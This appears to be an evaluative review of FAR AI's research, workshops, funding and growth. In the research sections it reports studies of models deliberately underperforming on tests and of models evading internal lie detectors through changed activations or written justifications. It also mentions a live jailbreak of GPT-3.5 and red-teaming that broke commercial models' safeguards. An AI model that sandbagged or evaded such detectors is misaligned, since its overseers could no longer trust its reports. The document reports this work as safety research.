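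Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power each side needs. On logarithmic scales, they plotted the amount an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the amount the defender uses for adversarial training. On the spam task, the slope of this line was below 1 at every model size, so when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. Attackers had the advantage, as in Go. But larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour, and if that trend continues, attacks will eventually require more computing power than defence.

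That condition may not hold, given how often the inverse-scaling trends reversed. The largest models in the study were also small by commercial standards, and companies combine adversarial training with other defences. The study answered one question from the research update by showing that adversarial training needs fewer examples as models grow. It also gave less reason to hope that scale alone would make models robust. It did not produce a general formula for the computing power needed to break a model, because the trends differed too much between tasks.

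### How a network plans

The second aim was to find out how networks learn to plan. According to the research update, this matters for safety because a system that plans well might, in an unfamiliar situation, pursue the wrong goal just as competently as the right one.

FAR AI studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks had learned by trial and error, and nobody had programmed them to look ahead. In the early results, summarised in *All Publications*, one network held a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps in advance. It sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. An April 2025 paper presented what FAR AI calls the first mechanistic evidence that networks trained this way can learn to plan.

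In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the procedure. The network stores future moves in particular channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. It extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each goal. At an obstacle it places negative values, which spread back along the path and erase the last few steps, leaving room for another route. This is a form of search with backtracking.

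This plan produced the clearest scientific result of the three, but it is less directly relevant to safety. Sokoban has one fixed, known goal, so these studies explain how a network plans but not how to discover what goal an unfamiliar system is pursuing.

### Testing explanations of networks

The third plan was to compare ways of testing interpretability claims. Researchers often claim that a particular "circuit", a small part of a network, performs a certain task, but they have no agreed way to check. FAR AI intended to classify the existing tests, choose tasks that a good explanation should help with (such as predicting a model's behaviour), and find out which tests best identified helpful explanations.

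Only part of this appeared. *All Publications* lists three relevant papers from July 2024. One found that the usual scores for circuits depend partly on choices researchers make when calculating them. Another examined three published circuits and found that two failed to match the full model even on ordinary inputs. The third, *InterpBench*, supplies networks whose circuits are known in advance, so researchers can test their methods against the right answer. These papers show that the problem is real, and *InterpBench* is useful for working on it. But the list contains no study of whether better-scoring explanations help people predict what a model will do, which was the main part of the plan.

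### The turn towards deception and persuasion

FAR AI's interests have changed considerably since the review. *All Publications* lists 31 entries from January 2025 to February 2026. Eight deal with deception or persuasion, and the page lists nothing earlier under those topics. Another ten are listed under robustness, and most of these test the safeguards developers build into their models, often finding serious weaknesses.

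The persuasion studies measure how well models can persuade people and whether they will try when asked. In one, GPT-4o was as good at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. Another asked models to argue for extreme positions, such as support for violent radicalisation. By February 2026, recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

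Some of the deception research examines whether testers can tell when a model is deliberately underperforming. In a contest, one team hid this behaviour and another looked for it, but could not reliably detect it by studying the models' outputs. Further training restored the models' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so testers could mistake them for deliberately underperforming ones.

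Other papers address the concern behind the Go attacks, that a system in training will exploit the weaknesses of whatever scores it. In these papers, the scorer is a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. A June 2025 paper found that training against such a detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading detection. For the model to become more honest, the detector has to catch a high proportion of lies, and the training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In a February 2026 study using a coding task, some models evaded the detector by changing their internal activity, and others by writing justifications for their deception. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model suppressed both forms of evasion.

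## What did FAR AI do to build the field, and did its plans to grow come true?

FAR AI ran a coworking space, FAR Labs, for people already working on AI safety. It intended its events to also reach machine-learning researchers who had not yet joined the field.

### A shared office in Berkeley

FAR Labs had about 30 members by October 2023 and 40 by December, most of them from four organisations. FAR AI was aiming for 40 to 50, so FAR Labs reached the bottom of that range within nine months of opening.

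A shared office could speed up research in two ways. First, FAR AI's operations staff find and furnish rooms, arrange meals and look after visitors for everybody at FAR Labs, work that researchers in a new group often end up doing themselves. Second, people who eat together hear about each other's unfinished work. A researcher may learn over lunch that somebody has already tried an idea, or meet the person who can help with it. The weekly seminar is a more formal way to share work, with speakers presenting recent research for criticism.

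Members' fees paid for the office's day-to-day costs, and at first the office broke even or made a slight loss. Grants were to pay for visitors, training and workshops. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space* records a grant of $280,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a later grant of $1.7 million over three years. That comes to about $570,000 a year, or $14,000 for each of 40 members. This is a large subsidy for an office that FAR AI had hoped its members would eventually support themselves, even if much of the money goes on visitors and programmes.

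FAR AI's newsletter *2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports more than 1,000 visitor-days, or about four visitors on an average working day. Seminar speakers that year included Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. In November 2026, FAR AI's *Programs* page still listed free visits of up to four weeks and longer memberships priced to cover running costs.

The membership of FAR Labs has hardly grown. According to a September 2025 job advert, *Co-working Space Manager*, over 40 people worked there, about the same as in December 2023. Meanwhile, FAR AI's own staff grew from 12 to more than 30. If that count includes them and most of them work in Berkeley, the office may have had fewer people from outside FAR AI in 2025 than when the review came out.

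The forty members show that people wanted desks, but not that anyone's research went faster. To test that, FAR AI would have to compare its members with similar researchers who worked elsewhere, which would be difficult with so few people. The new manager's duties in the advert include tracking how satisfied members are, but members would rate a comfortable office highly whether or not it helped their work. The fees are slightly better evidence, because research groups with other options chose to pay them.

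### Who were the 160 researchers?

Two very different events lie behind the review's claim to have organised events for more than 160 machine-learning researchers.

The first was the International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. FAR AI organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

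They released a joint statement on the eve of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The text, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), warns that AI may threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". The signatories wanted governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and submit their most advanced models to independent audits. They also wanted "red lines". Developers would have to satisfy regulators in advance that their systems would not cross any, and if a system did cross one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. They called on leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund outside safety research in at least the same proportion.

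These are strong demands, but the statement leaves out the hardest details, since it sets no capability threshold and names no red line. That probably made it easier for scientists from rival countries to sign, and it left much for later meetings to settle.

The New Orleans Alignment Workshop was much closer to the field-building the review describes. FAR AI held it just before NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, when many researchers were travelling to the city anyway. Open Philanthropy contributed $166,500, about $1,100 per attendee. Tan describes 12 talks, 25 very short ones and a keynote by Bengio. Zico Kolter jailbroke GPT-3.5 live, getting it to explain how to hotwire a car. Collin Burns presented OpenAI's experiments on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Gillian Hadfield, who had signed the Ditchley statement, argued for a national registry of AI systems.

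The figure of 160 roughly matches the 19 people who signed the Ditchley statement plus the more than 140 FAR AI expected in New Orleans. Only the 19 had attended an event by the time the review appeared on the forums.

The forecast was sound. Including the 149 people who came to New Orleans, the total was 168, although at least four people (Bengio, Gleave, Hadfield and Roger Grosse) took part in both events. The lower total in the site version of *What's New at FAR.AI* is consistent with counting only New Orleans.

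"ML researchers" is a loose description, since the signatories at Ditchley included specialists in law and policy. In New Orleans, participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, among other places, so some were already working on safety. It is hard to tell from the total how many people were new to the subject, which matters most if the aim is to enlarge the field.

FAR AI also wanted to reach people who would never come to a workshop. It worked with Sage Futures to build the AI Digest, a website that explains to non-specialists how quickly language models are improving. The review gives no readership figures for the site. FAR AI was also preparing interviews with safety researchers about their theory of change, meaning how they expect their work to reduce the danger from AI. It has since published recordings of many seminars and workshop talks, which give a technical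 audience some of what the interviews were meant to provide.

### What became of the dialogues and workshops?

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the first dialogue, founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. The forum operated at first as a project within FAR AI. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* lists two more meetings from that period, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September. Participants in Beijing discussed red lines again, and those in Venice called for governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

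In *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR AI announced that the Forum had become an independent non-profit, with Gleave on its board. The dialogues' website, IDAIS, lists a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, on AI systems that deceive people. The Forum is the best example of FAR AI acting as an incubator, because it started there, used FAR AI's legal status and staff experience, and continued after leaving. However, it was a diplomatic project, and the review had used the word "incubator" for research.

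It is much harder to say whether the dialogues have changed any government's behaviour. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties. The precedent is encouraging about what such meetings can do over decades, but it is not evidence that these dialogues have had an effect. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) also calls such events promising, drawing partly on research into unofficial diplomacy, but it was published on the day of the Ditchley press release, far too early to judge that meeting's results.

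Neither source is independent. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the Venice meeting, and Heide was the press contact for the Ditchley meeting.

FAR AI kept the Alignment Workshops. Researchers from AI companies and universities had organised the first, in San Francisco, and New Orleans was the second. FAR AI's *Past Events* and *News* pages and its workshop reports give these attendance figures:

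| Workshop | Participants |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, February 2023 | 80 |
| New Orleans, December 2023 | 149 |
| Singapore, April 2025 | over 150 |
| San Diego, December 2025 | over 300 |
| London, March 2026 | over 200 |
| Seoul, July 2026 | nearly 200 |

Two more took place in 2024, in Vienna and in Santa Cruz, California. Attendance has grown since 2023, although the San Diego workshop is still the largest. FAR AI usually holds the workshops alongside a big machine-learning conference, as it did in New Orleans, San Diego and Seoul.

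The workshops' topics have become more practical. The New Orleans workshop introduced researchers to the main approaches and to one another. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes an effort to turn the field into an engineering discipline, with trustworthy measurements and enforceable standards. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, the guests include policymakers as well as researchers.

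FAR AI has also started events for people who don't build AI. Its Washington conference on technical ideas for AI policy drew more than 150 people in 2025 and more than 200 in 2026, and another event brought together journalists and AI experts. In November 2026 the *Events* page listed only two forthcoming events, policy conferences in Brussels and Washington. A third Alignment Workshop for 2026, which FAR AI had planned for the Bay Area that winter, was not listed. Without it, the series stays at two workshops a year, as in 2024 and 2025.

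### Do the workshops work?

A fair test would follow the participants for a year or two, count how many moved into safety research or wrote papers with people they had met there, and compare them with similar researchers who had not attended. The *Past Events* page has testimonials instead. Dragan calls the workshop "my go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of UT Austin calls it the most productive academic event per unit of time he has been to. FAR AI chose these quotations, and Dragan has been one of its speakers.

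*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) gives a more informative account of the London workshop, by somebody with no such role. The writer, a newcomer with a background in physics and industry, had three or four one-to-one meetings a day, besides conversations over coffee and meals. In separate meetings, two people recommended the same researcher, whose work overlapped with the writer's project on making models forget dangerous knowledge. That researcher then criticised the project as a reviewer would criticise a paper. Another researcher, whom the writer met by chance during a break, suggested that they work together later.

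This account comes from one satisfied participant writing in the same month, and the collaboration was still only a possibility. But it shows how a workshop can help, by putting people with matching problems in touch within two days.

The same writer was already on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop got in. A workshop this selective may be very good at connecting people who have already chosen the field, but it can't bring many new people into it.

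In April 2024, FAR AI held a smaller event for scientists who had separately arrived at similar ideas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They wrote a joint position paper setting out the approach, which they called "Guaranteed Safe AI".

The funders' public notices explain only what the money is for. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) announces $1.8 million over two years for FAR AI's events and outreach, to help "build and coordinate" the fields of AI safety research and governance. It contains no assessment of the earlier events. Open Philanthropy presumably liked the first year's work, since it had seen that work when it made this grant and gave far more than it had for New Orleans. That is some evidence in the work's favor, but it is the opinion of one funder, which had already decided that this kind of work was worth supporting.

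### Did FAR AI get the staff and money it wanted?

In December 2023 FAR AI wanted to hire up to five more technical staff within a year, but it had secured funding for only one or two. Gleave and McLean asked readers to fund the rest.

Two years later FAR AI had 15 researchers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If "researchers" means roughly the same as the five "technical staff" of 2023, it had added about ten people. That is the pace FAR AI had hoped for in the review, although it may have grown more slowly than that in the first year and faster in the second.

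The money grew faster. FAR AI obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, over ten times what it had spent in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments can cover several years. With this money FAR AI planned to:

- grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within about a year
- set up a team to turn technical findings into policy proposals
- train more than 20 fellows a year
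- hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two

An earlier newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), set an 18-month deadline for doubling the team. Both deadlines fall in 2027.

The planned fellowships resemble the short contracts FAR AI began with in 2022. *From Discovery to Deployment*, a newsletter from early 2026, describes paid posts of three to six months, each on one research project, with a possible route to a permanent job. In July, FAR AI also opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026). One of its projects there, with a Singapore government agency, tests how persuasive chatbots are.

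As in 2023, FAR AI had more plans than it could pay for, even with $30 million. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* asks for up to $4 million more a year for work that existing donors don't fund, including attempts to break models' safeguards and research on persuasion.

The list of funders also bears on its independence. The best-known are Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another is the AI Safety Fund, backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. FAR AI tests those companies' models and publishes the weaknesses it finds. It argues that having several funders protects its independence, which is reasonable as long as no single one dominates, but the announcement doesn't say how much each gave.

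FAR AI has also become a funder, with $12 million from Coefficient Giving to pass on to academics and independent researchers. *Grantmaking*, written while the donor was still called Open Philanthropy, lists four grants, including one to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich for work on several kinds of attack. Researchers can apply only if trusted experts nominate them, because FAR AI has too few people to assess proposals, but it promises open calls "soon". In November 2026 the *Programs* page listed the same four grants, and open calls were still promised soon. A shortage of staff time had also limited FAR AI's research in 2023, when Gleave and McLean regretted that their researchers couldn't develop more agendas.

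### From "incubator" to "adoption"

FAR AI used to introduce itself as an incubator and accelerator, but in 2026 it calls itself "an AI security research and adoption non-profit". "Security" fits because FAR AI now spends much of its time breaking the safeguards on commercial models. "Adoption" is the bigger change, because it concerns what happens to research after it succeeds.

The review had left that open, but the 2026 plan covers each step from idea to use. FAR AI's own researchers develop the idea, workshops and grants draw in others, and FAR AI then builds a version that works on models close to the most advanced ones. Finally, it tries to get the method into use by testing companies' models before release and advising developers and governments.

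FAR AI tries to give companies that don't want to adopt safeguards a reason to do so. In July 2026 it began publishing a ranking of how well leading models resist misuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Because the ranking is public, a company near the bottom has a commercial motive to improve, whatever it thinks about safety research.

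Adoption is also easier to check than field-building. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, FAR AI found a way past all the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests as they came in. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI dealt with the weakness before the release. That account is FAR AI's own, but OpenAI could confirm or deny it because it describes a specific change to one product.
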